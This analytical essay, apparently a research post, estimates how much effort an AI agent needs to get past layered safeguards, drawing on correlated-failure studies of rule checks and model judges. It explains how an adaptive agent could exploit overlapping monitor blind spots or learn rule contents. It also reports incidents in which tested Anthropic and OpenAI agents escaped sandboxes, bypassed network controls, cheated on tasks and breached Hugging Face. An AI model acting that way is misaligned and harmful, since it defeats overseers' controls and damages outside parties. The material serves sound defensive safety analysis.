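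In an attack graph, the shared flaw is an extra arrow from the position before the first layer to the position behind the third. Since the arrow may not exist, the analyst calculates the graph with and without it, and weights the results by 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the effort required for each arrow is an average under the constant-rate model, and the agent works on the flaw and the layers at the same time. Its chance of getting through within 120 units of elapsed effort is then about 68% with the extra arrow and 12% without it. The weighted chance is 23%, nearly double the chance for the three layers alone.

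A simulation should sample once per run whether the shared flaw exists and apply the result to all three layers. Sampling separately for each layer would leave all three open in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of runs instead of 20%.

Some common causes aren't steps the agent takes. For example, an overloaded computer might delay both the action check and the alarm. The analyst can treat the overload as a condition of the whole graph, with its own probability and step costs. Littlewood and Strigini similarly include such conditions in the description of the attack, so an attack under heavy load and the same attack under light load are separate types.

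### Counting distinct flaws

An analyst who can't estimate the effort needed to find an unknown flaw can at least count how many different ones an attacker would need. A zero-day flaw is one that the public doesn't yet know about. The k-zero-day safety measure is the smallest number, k, of distinct zero-day flaws that would let an attacker reach a given target. If an agent has to escape two nested sandboxes that run on the same software, a single flaw may get it through both, in which case k is 1. Using different software for the outer sandbox could raise k to 2.

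Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks against Zero-Day Attacks*, measure diversity by dividing the smallest number of distinct flaws on any route by the smallest number of steps on any route. In their example network, the shortest route has three steps, but an attacker can reach the target with two distinct flaws because a web service appears more than once, so the measure is 2/3. A value of 1 would mean that replacing duplicated software could not raise the minimum number of distinct flaws.

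A route with more steps can cost less than a shorter one if some of its steps share a flaw. Suppose finding a flaw costs 100 units and using it again costs 5. A three-step route that needs three distinct flaws then costs 300, while a four-step route through the same network that needs only two costs 2 × 100 + 2 × 5, or 210.

Wang and colleagues also propose a measure that takes all routes into account. They assign each step a probability of success, which is higher if the attacker has already used the same flaw elsewhere. With their invented probabilities, the chance of reaching the target is 0.7% if every use of the web service needs a new flaw, and 1.03% if the attacker can reuse one. The ratio of the two, 0.68, is their measure of the network's existing diversity.

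Diversity weakens a system when it gives an attacker more ways in. Wang and colleagues describe two web servers that both have access to a storage server. Suppose each kind of server software has an 8% chance of containing a usable flaw. If compromising either web server is enough to reach the storage server, running different software on them raises the attacker's chance from 8% to about 15%, because a flaw in either kind will do. If the attacker had to get through both web servers, the same change would lower the chance from 8% to 0.64%. Similarly, two different checks on one action make a breach harder for an AI agent, but two different tools that can each read the confidential data give it an extra way to reach that data.

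Counting flaws doesn't require estimates of step costs, but its main weakness is that it ignores differences in those costs. Wang and colleagues treat every piece of software as equally likely to contain a zero-day flaw, which they list as a limitation. A k of 2 could mean two flaws that cost $50 each to find or two that cost $100,000 each. The count also misses weaknesses outside the software, such as one employee who approves requests for both layers.

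### Separate keys and separate designs

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculate how much diversity adds to an attacker's effort in one system, an electric motor and its controller. The two exchange encrypted messages over three channels, and each accepts the message that a majority of channels deliver. An attacker who can forge messages on two channels can cause an accident. The designer can use the same encryption key on all three channels or a different key on each.

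The attacker has narrowed the possible keys to a limited set and tries them one at a time. Let τ be the number of attempts divided by the size of that set. With one shared key, the chance of success is τ. With separate keys, the attacker does best to finish one channel before starting on another, and for τ up to 1 the chance of finding two keys is about τ²/2. To reach a chance of success Q, the attacker therefore needs an effort of Q in the first case and √(2Q) in the second:

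| Chance of success | Effort with one shared key | Effort with separate keys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |

The mean effort only doubles, because the attacker has to find two keys instead of one. But an attacker who accepts a 2% chance of success needs ten times the effort. Separate keys therefore give the most protection against an attacker with a small budget, who also gains the most from a shared flaw in the three-layer example. In both cases, the mean does not show how large the effect is for this attacker.

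Separate keys are no help if the encryption itself has a serious flaw that the attacker knows about. Against that danger, the designer can buy the encryption for each channel from a different supplier. If a fraction q of the many products on the market has such a flaw, a system with one product is open to forgery with probability q. With three different products, at least two must be flawed, and the probability is

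3q² − 2q³.

If q is 10%, this is 2.8%. Using two products across the three channels adds no protection against forgery, because the product used on two channels decides the outcome and is still flawed with probability q.

Diversity has the opposite effect on secrecy. An attacker who only wants to read the messages needs one flawed channel, and the probability that at least one of three products is flawed is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Likewise, using different designs helps protect a developer against an AI agent that has to defeat several layers to do harm, but hurts if the agent needs only one weak copy of the data.

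For these results, Gashi and colleagues assume that the designer assigns the keys independently and that finding one key doesn't help the attacker find another. They also warn that flaws in different products may not arise or be discovered independently. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, programs written from the same specification did fail together.

### An attacker who chooses the attack

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that common AI safety methods may all fail in the same situations. When the online magazine Foom reported on the paper in 2025, a reader objected that studying correlated failures "doesn't matter when you have an intelligent adversary". Such an adversary can cause failures to coincide when they normally would not. The Foom article's author called the criticism valid.

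The example of plain and disguised actions supports the objection. The joint miss rate was 4.2% when 10% of harmful actions were disguised. An agent that knows which disguises work would use them for every harmful action, and both checks would miss 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%, of those actions. The correlation between the checks would fall from 0.36 to zero, because every attack would be equally hard to catch. A developer who measured only the correlation would think the safeguards had improved, even though the joint miss rate had risen about tenfold.

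Littlewood and Strigini had argued that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, against the related objection that the attacker knows what he is doing. Engineers had once made a similar objection about software errors, because a program that fails on an input will always fail on it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that both objections confuse how a failure happens with when it will happen. The owner of a system doesn't know what an attacker will try or when an attempt will succeed, and the attacker doesn't fully know the system. Probability is the right tool for both kinds of uncertainty, even if it expresses a degree of belief about a single event instead of a frequency.

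This is a good defence of using probabilities, but it doesn't justify carrying an average from one set of attacks over to another. As Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge, the attacker controls the mix of attacks, which is P(x) in the formula for the joint miss rate. The developer's uncertainty is then about how much the agent knows. If the agent picks a disguised action half the time, the joint miss rate is about 21%. An agent that can read the checks' documentation or practise on a copy of them might raise that to nearly 41%.

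A developer can limit the harm from the agent's choice of attack by measuring miss rates for each type of attack and using the worst type's rate instead of the average. For the two checks with opposite strengths, the joint miss rate is 0.8% for both code changes and data transfers, so the agent gains nothing by choosing between them. Even if the checks' misses overlap completely within each type, the joint miss rate can't exceed the better check's rate of 2%. This bound holds whichever listed type the agent chooses, but it doesn't cover a type the developer failed to list, or an agent that can pick out the hardest cases within a type.

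Against deterministic layers such as permission rules, the agent can choose individual actions, because an action that passes two rules once will pass them every time. How much effort the agent needs to find such an action remains uncertain. Suppose that 1% of the actions an agent might try would get past both rules, and that each attempt has a 5% chance of ending in a shutdown. An agent choosing at random succeeds before detection with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%. If knowing the rules helps it search better and raises its success rate to 50% per attempt, the probability rises to 0.50/0.55, or about 91%, even though the rules are the same.

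Littlewood and Strigini also restrict their argument to new kinds of intrusion, because attackers may use a known hole intensively until someone closes it. They expect statistics to work best for large crowds of vandals, whose behaviour is fairly predictable, and hardly at all for a single attack by a hostile government. Identical copies of one AI model tend to try the same ideas, so a crowd of thousands of them isn't predictable just because it is large.

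Yang similarly warns that measured correlations describe a particular collection of actions and are "not a worst-case statement". Testing each layer separately against an attacker who adapts to it doesn't solve the problem either. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker may get a harmful request past each of two layers using different wordings, even though no single wording gets past both. Separate tests would then make the stack look weaker than it is. Giving both layers the same fixed inputs measures their overlap only on those inputs, and in a real stack one layer may change what the next one receives. To learn what an adaptive attacker can achieve, a developer has to let one attack the whole stack.

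## Measured overlap in the failures of AI safeguards

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai checked seven ways of training or designing a safe AI system against seven conditions that might defeat them. These conditions include a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, AI systems colluding against their overseers, and developers refusing to accept the cost of a technique.

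For each of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai asked whether the technique would have a real chance of failing under that condition. For example, they considered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They judged it vulnerable to very large gains in capability, because people can't rate work they don't understand, but safe from collusion, because no second AI takes part. If an AI does the rating instead, the technique is also vulnerable to collusion.

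The techniques that are easiest to adopt shared the most weaknesses. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings and having a weak supervisor train a stronger model all fail under the same five conditions because they rely on the same standard training process. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, shares only one weakness with representation engineering, which alters how a model represents concepts such as honesty. That weakness, which six of the seven techniques have, is that a model may still generalize dangerously from its training.

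Dung and Mai call their work an "exploratory theoretical analysis", and it contains no measurements. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. Their table treats one technique, in which a person divides a task among weaker AIs, as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but their text says those AIs may be prone to both. A count of shared failure conditions also doesn't show how likely each condition is. If faked good behaviour is the main danger, two techniques that share only that weakness add little protection to each other. Dung and Mai also set aside monitoring and other controls on a deployed system, so their analysis bears more on whether an agent will attempt a breach than on how much effort the breach would take.

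### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang measured the overlap between automated checks that examine an agent's actions before they run. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check compared the text of each action with 174 fixed rules. The other four used language models as judges, namely GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

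Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed more, at 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

To compare different stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the number is

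n = ln P / ln g.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, including 29 that both missed, so n is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or 1.32. Two independent layers would give 2, so the second judge counts as about a third of an independent layer.

When layers overlap completely, n equals 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 1% of actions and another misses 10%, n is 1.33 even when the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports the value of n for complete overlap next to each result.

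The checks could also answer "review", which passes the action to a person. The rates above count that answer as a catch. Yang's strict definition counts it as a miss, because the check itself hasn't stopped the action. Under the strict definition, some of the results are:

| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by every layer, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Value for complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
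| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |

Each of the six pairs of judges counted as between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while each of the four pairs of the rules with a judge counted as between 1.86 and 2.09. Four judges together counted as fewer layers than one judge with the rules. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its pairs with the other four each counted as between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

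The strict definition matters most for GPT-5.5, which answered "review" on 47 of the dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person stops all 47 in time, and 9.8% if nobody stops any.

Miss rates can differ greatly between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed about 4% but raised false alarms on 20%. The gap between the two kinds of pair was more stable than these individual rates, and it reappeared when Yang collected the verdicts again with fixed model versions.

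### What another layer adds

A layer's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to a stack. Under the strict definition, 32 dangerous actions got past all three Claude judges. The rules caught 28 of them and GPT-5.5 caught 13, although GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the rules on its own.

An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but added nothing to the stack, because the three judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught two or three that a stack of three judges had let through. A layer improves a stack only by catching actions that the other layers miss, and its miss rate doesn't measure this.

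A layer also needs a low miss rate. In the part of Yang's collection that dealt mainly with cloud services and software infrastructure, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Even if its failures were independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the partner missed.

Yang also did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The 1.3% rests on seven joint misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang decided to count a pair as independent only if a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs passed. For GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with a miss by the rules doing anything from cutting the odds of a miss by the judge to a third to raising them tenfold.

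Results on another team's collection of risky commands give more reason for caution. All the layers missed most of these commands, and the failures of the paired rules and judges were slightly less than halfway from complete overlap to independence.

### Same requests, same wording or the whole stack

Yang showed every layer the same fixed actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead ran automated attackers that adjusted their requests to the safeguards. They placed seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and used 100 harmful requests. Their study separates three quantities:

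- **Shared vulnerability:** whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker can word each request differently for each safeguard.
- **Shared misses:** whether two safeguards miss the same request in the same wording.
- **Stack breach rate:** how often the attacker gets a harmful request past all the safeguards together.

For shared vulnerability on Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards could not be distinguished from the correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. The pairs, which leave out the guard model (a separate language model that classifies requests and answers), had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. The two unprotected runs had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The highest pair exceeded this baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline ranged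 from 0.56 to 0.66.

Differences in how readily the unprotected model complied with each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation between safeguard failures. A developer therefore can't use these correlations to decide which safeguard to replace. The safeguards still aren't independent, since layers with a correlation of 0.6 often fail together whatever the reason.

The results for shared misses show that a correlation can be misleading. On Vicuna, four of the seven safeguards left the model's answer unchanged for at least 770 of 800 attacks. Two of these blocked nothing, so their correlation was 1. On Llama-2, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attacks, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the results were almost the same as without the safeguard. Its block rate of 64% is therefore a poor measure of the protection it provides.

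On Vicuna, the full stack of seven safeguards had a breach rate of about 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The attacker succeeded against each of the other six safeguards, tested individually, on 65% to 75% of attempts. If their failures were independent, multiplying those rates would give a breach rate of 14% for the six together. Counting the requests that succeeded against all six in separate tests predicts 47%. The actual rate against the six combined was 57%.

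Here, separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was, though they can also make a stack look weaker. The same happened on Llama-2, where the six safeguards had a breach rate of 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between layers, which separate tests can't reveal. Interactions also made the stack worse for ordinary users. On Vicuna, all seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, but only 60 of these were refused by any safeguard running alone.

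When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a different automated attacker, the miss rate of the guard model, which had seemed the only layer worth keeping, rose from 0.03 to 0.19. The new attacker did worse against the other six safeguards, which is unsurprising because it tried a median of 24 wordings per request, compared with 720 for the original attacker. Dividing the median number of wordings by the miss rate gives a rough breach effort for the guard model of 24,000 wordings per success with the original attacker and about 125 with the new one. The guard model therefore looks almost 200 times harder to breach in the original test than in the new one, if every wording takes the same effort to produce.

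These results don't contradict Yang's finding about rules. The only safeguard in the stack that used no AI model blocked just 7 of the 800 attacks on Vicuna, so the experiment couldn't show whether a working rule layer would fail separately from the others.

### Mistakes that different models share

Much larger studies of ordinary questions also find that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

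A check that either allows or blocks an action can fail on a dangerous action only by allowing it, so the protection from stacking checks depends on how often two checks err on the same case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this overlap in GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by having them pick the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two such models with 8% error rates would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

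Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong at once on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected from independent errors. The 2.2 figure isn't comparable with Yang's count of layers, because Kohli's panel decides by majority, whereas any single layer in a stack can block an action.

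Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

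Studies differ on how much of the overlap comes from some cases being harder. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explained 71% of the correlation on Vicuna, and Yang found that it explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. Kohli found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main test. This may be partly because Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about the answer, while the other two studies measured it by how often AI systems failed. A case can be easy for people but hard for most language models, and an attacker would look for such cases.

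### Whether overlap grows with capability

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company and size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and adjusted for the agreement expected by chance given each model's accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, so their results may not hold for checks on an agent's actions.

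The overlap between two particular models' errors evidently depends on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a weaker group had an average correlation of 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

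Better models can make fewer joint errors even when their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer errors overall. In one of the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a group of smaller open models had an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16% of cases. Two of the three leading models would both be wrong on only 4.8%, despite their higher correlation. On a set of safety questions, however, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the smaller ones, and their correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the smaller models. Two leading models would both be wrong on about 21% of those questions, and two smaller ones on about 19%.

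Pairing a strong model with a weaker one may therefore be better than pairing two strong ones. On the general questions, the correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one averaged only 0.07. But the weaker model must still catch enough to be useful, as Yang's results for the rules on cloud services show.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. The study tested answers to knowledge questions, not harmful actions, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent might accept the agent's mistaken reasoning for the same reasons the agent did.

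Buying the monitor from another company removes only some of what it shares with the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that companies typically train their models on overlapping public data. Monitors can also fail together because they read the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three strong models judging an agent's proposal to pay an invoice. If all three read the same false invoice email, it could mislead them all. A judge that checked the paying company's own purchase records would have a separate chance of noticing the fraud.

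### What carries over to a capable adaptive agent

No attacker adapted to the safeguards in Yang's study. An agent could get past them more often than the overall joint miss rate suggests by choosing where to act. Under the strict definition, the rules and Haiku jointly missed 2.5% of dangerous actions overall, but 8% in the part of the study on cloud services. An agent that could reach its goal through cloud services alone would face the higher rate, even if it knew nothing about how either check works.

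Knowing the rules would help the agent more. The three Claude judges and the rules together missed 4 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 0.7%. An agent that considered only actions the rules allow would face only the judges. If the judges were as accurate on those actions as on the whole collection, the joint miss rate would be 5.7%, about eight times as high. The rules overlapped least with the other layers in Yang's test, but they are also the layer whose protection an agent could remove completely by learning its contents.

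Once the agent finds an action that the rules allow, it can reuse that action until the developer changes the rules, so the effort of finding it counts only once in an attack graph. The judges' verdicts can vary between similar actions, so the agent still risks detection on every attempt.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers did adapt, but each used a single automated method and sent single requests to a chatbot. A capable agent could combine methods and spread a harmful task over many actions that look harmless individually. The protected models had only about seven billion parameters and were three years old when the study appeared. Newer safeguards may be harder to fool, but newer attackers are also more capable, so the 3% and the 19% don't give a range for current systems. The difference between them does show that a miss rate measured against one attacker isn't an upper limit for another,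 even one that makes far fewer attempts.

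## How estimates have compared with actual breaches

Researchers have seldom tested their estimates of breach effort against real attacks. In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed 90 papers that put numbers on security and found it unclear whether most of the methods gave valid results, because few researchers had compared those results with data from systems in use. Many had also borrowed their assumptions from other fields. Most attack-graph calculations, for example, assume a constant rate of success, which came from reliability engineering.

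### Times between break-ins

In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) describe what they believed was the first experiment to collect data for forecasting security faults. They let final-year computer engineering students attack 22 workstations and a file server that other people were using. The students had ordinary accounts, and the researchers planted no weaknesses. The researchers chose students of similar skill because they did not know how to convert a difference in expertise into effort. The system's administrator mostly acted when something broke or a user complained, so the students had little reason to fear detection.

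In the later experiments, pairs of students made 59 breaches. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, proposed that an attack has three phases: attackers rarely succeed while they are learning, succeed much more often once they start on the standard attacks, and rarely succeed when they have to invent new ones. During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches occurred at a constant rate.

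The exponential result supports a constant rate only for attackers who know what to try and still have known methods left. Suppose learning takes 20 hours, during which nothing succeeds, and the standard phase then takes 10 hours on average. The mean time to a breach is 30 hours, and a constant rate with that mean gives a 28% chance of a breach in the first 10 hours, although the true chance is zero. An AI model has done much of its learning in training, so its learning phase may be short. But if the developer has already closed every known weakness, the agent has to start in the third phase, which the exponential result doesn't cover.

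Hannes Holm reached a different answer with far more data in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2013), which analysed 203,025 intrusions on 261,757 computers. Log-normal and Pareto distributions fitted the times to compromise better than the exponential did. Both have heavier tails, so very long waits are more common than they would be if intrusions occurred at a constant rate.

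The two findings are compatible if each computer has its own constant rate. Suppose half the computers in a group take 10 hours to breach on average and the other half take 190. The mean is 100 hours, but the results differ greatly from those for a single rate with the same mean:

| | One rate for all | Two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Breached within 10 hours | 10% | 34% |
| Still intact after 500 hours | 0.7% | 3.6% |
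| Average further effort if intact after 100 hours | 100 hours | 190 hours |

The students were alike and attacked one system, so their rates could not vary much. Holm's computers were less uniform. Holm also measured calendar time, so some of the long waits may come from machines that nobody attacked. Littlewood and colleagues had proposed measuring effort instead for this reason.

Mean efforts still add up along a single route, whatever their distribution, but the formulas for memoryless and total-memory attackers depend on constant rates, and so does any estimate of an early success. If an agent can spend 10 hours on each of ten unrelated systems from the group above, it has a 98% chance of breaching at least one, compared with 63% under a single rate. The variation in rates also matters to a developer with only one sandbox, because nobody knows whether that sandbox is one of the easy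 ones. The analyst should run the graph calculation once for each rate, as when two experts give different estimates.

### Scores and graphs tested in exercises

*Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) tested whether published severity scores can replace measurements of attackers' effort. It compared 18 metrics, each combining the scores of a system's vulnerabilities differently, with the time attackers needed in 34 successful attacks. The attacks took place during an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. The correlations were low, and the researchers concluded that scores alone don't accurately describe how long a breach takes.

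Measures that used only a system's most severe vulnerability were less promising than those that used all its vulnerabilities, so an analyst who estimates effort from the worst weakness alone discards useful information. But 34 attacks are too few to rank 18 measures precisely. Even if none of the measures were related to time to compromise, chance alone would give about one of them a correlation stronger than 0.34, positive or negative. The data also leave out systems that withstood every attempt, because they were never compromised.

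In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested the attack graph instead of the step costs. Their tool was MulVAL, which ATAG later adapted for language-model agents. They gave it the network layouts of eight fictitious organisations, with 199 machines in all, and the findings of a commercial vulnerability scanner. Two teams then attacked the networks for two days and reported which machines they had compromised and which routes they had tried.

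The teams compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to compromise, but fewer than 10% of those it had marked as possible. Random guesses would have been more accurate. Sommestad and Sandström attribute the poor result mainly to scanner errors and to how MulVAL interpreted vulnerability information.

When a graph contains no route to a machine, the estimated effort is infinite. For 29% of these machines, the true effort was at most two days of a team's work. The estimate was too high, which an upper bound allows. The machines marked as possible but not breached are harder to interpret. If the teams ignored them or ran out of time, the listed routes may still have been valid. But if the scanner reported weaknesses that weren't there, some of those routes didn't exist and their total effort was not an upper bound.

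A developer mapping its own sandbox doesn't depend on an outside scanner, but it can still be wrong about how the sandbox is configured.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven test runs, all in environments built by its partner Irregular. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models kept their safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released models, and their prompts set no limits on where they could search. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. With only that layer in place, a single mistake was enough to allow the incidents, and calculating joint miss rates would not have helped.

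The length of a run, between 10 and 34 hours, is a poor measure of how hard it was to leave the environment. In Anthropic's timeline, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action out of 1,881. It did not publish harmful software until about action 1,400, after which 15 outside systems ran it. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly the first 1,800 of its 2,074 actions on its assigned target. An analyst who counted every action in the Mythos 5 run as necessary for leaving the environment would overestimate the number needed about sixtyfold.

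No overseer stopped these runs. The Mythos 5 session timed out, and Opus 4.7 lost access when its target stopped responding. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 continued until it used up its token budget. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. An internal research model stopped by itself after recognising that it had attacked a real company. When Anthropic replayed that run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

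Anthropic also tested how safeguards that were absent from the first three incidents would have performed:

| Model | Classifiers for cyber misuse | Check on each action | Later review of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked the run | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would probably have missed it, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked the run | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |
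| Internal research model | Would have blocked the run | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have caught it, probably only because the model described the harm |

The action check was weak on one incident and the log review on another, so together they would probably have dealt with all three. The action check had instructions not to block intended exercise activity, and the research model's attack looked much like an ordinary exercise. Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled the log review. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them. The two layers failed for different reasons, but three incidents are far too few to estimate the correlation between their failures.

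A denied action doesn't end a session, but the check brings in the user after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions would all be denied 29% of the time at Mythos 5's denial rate, but only 0.03% of the time at the research model's. The classifiers are stricter, because a single flag can end the session. They would have ended these exercises almost immediately, since the assigned task was to attack a computer, so testers switch them off. This removes several layers at once during the tests in which a model tries hardest to break into something.

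Anthropic has since added clear limits in the prompt as another layer. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the latest message reminded it which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when that reminder was three turns old. This layer would not hinder a misaligned agent that had decided to ignore its instructions.

### A shared service at OpenAI

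OpenAI's agents had to get past more layers. They broke out during tests of their hacking ability and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own container, with separate controls on its network connections. It got software packages through an internal service, so the container never had to contact the public internet. OpenAI had disabled the classifiers that protect its released models, and the agents also ran without the usual system prompts and automatic review.

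The internal package service was the common cause. Separation between agents and separation from the internet both depended on it, although they looked like two layers. Many containers used the service with the same credentials, and it had its own internet connection. Agents that were supposed to work separately used it to leave one another messages, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. On July 9, the outbound network controls refused an agent's attempt to connect, but the agent then reached the internet through the package service.

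The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give these dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tries to reach the internet through the service and fails |
| May 26 | Agents succeed for the first time |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator powers over the service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but responders let the test continue |
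| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the service offline |
| July 7 | Tests resume after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects further suspicious activity and begins stopping the tests |

Agents first reached the internet 18 days after their first recorded attempt, but after the repairs they needed only about a day to reach it again. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. Clearing the service erased the agents' notes, but not what the model had learned in training. An estimate that treated each repaired system as new to the attacker would have been much too high.

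Under the formula of McQueen and colleagues, an expert needs 21 days on average to get in when no known vulnerability is usable. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw about a day after the tests resumed. If the rate of success is constant over time, one such expert would have about a 5% chance of succeeding within a day, and 21 experts working independently would need one day on average. Many agents were working at the same time, so the speed alone doesn't refute the formula. However, a developer who had read the 21 days as the time available to respond would have badly overestimated it.

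The alert on June 27 shows why detection and response need separate probabilities. The monitoring tool raised the alert, but the test continued, so the alert added nothing to d, the chance of a shutdown in the race formula. The response on July 5 was closer to the restart in the power-grid model of Outkin and colleagues, because it set the agents back without ending their chances. An internal team had also noticed some of the unauthorised access in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alert were not aware of the message board or its importance. The alert on July 19 came 54 days after the first successful connection.

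After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, agents in separate tests used it too, as one would expect when finding a way in takes more effort than reusing it. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If breaching a system gives agents the credentials for its monitor, the two layers may fail together.

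How much computation the agents used isn't known. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying only that the models used "a substantial amount of inference compute". Even an exact figure would overstate the effort the agents needed, because most of them had found the answer to their task days earlier by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. Their further attacks on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. To predict such an agent's behaviour, an analyst would have to know the gain it expected, even if that expectation was mistaken.

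OpenAI drew the lesson that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

### Other cases, and an attack from outside

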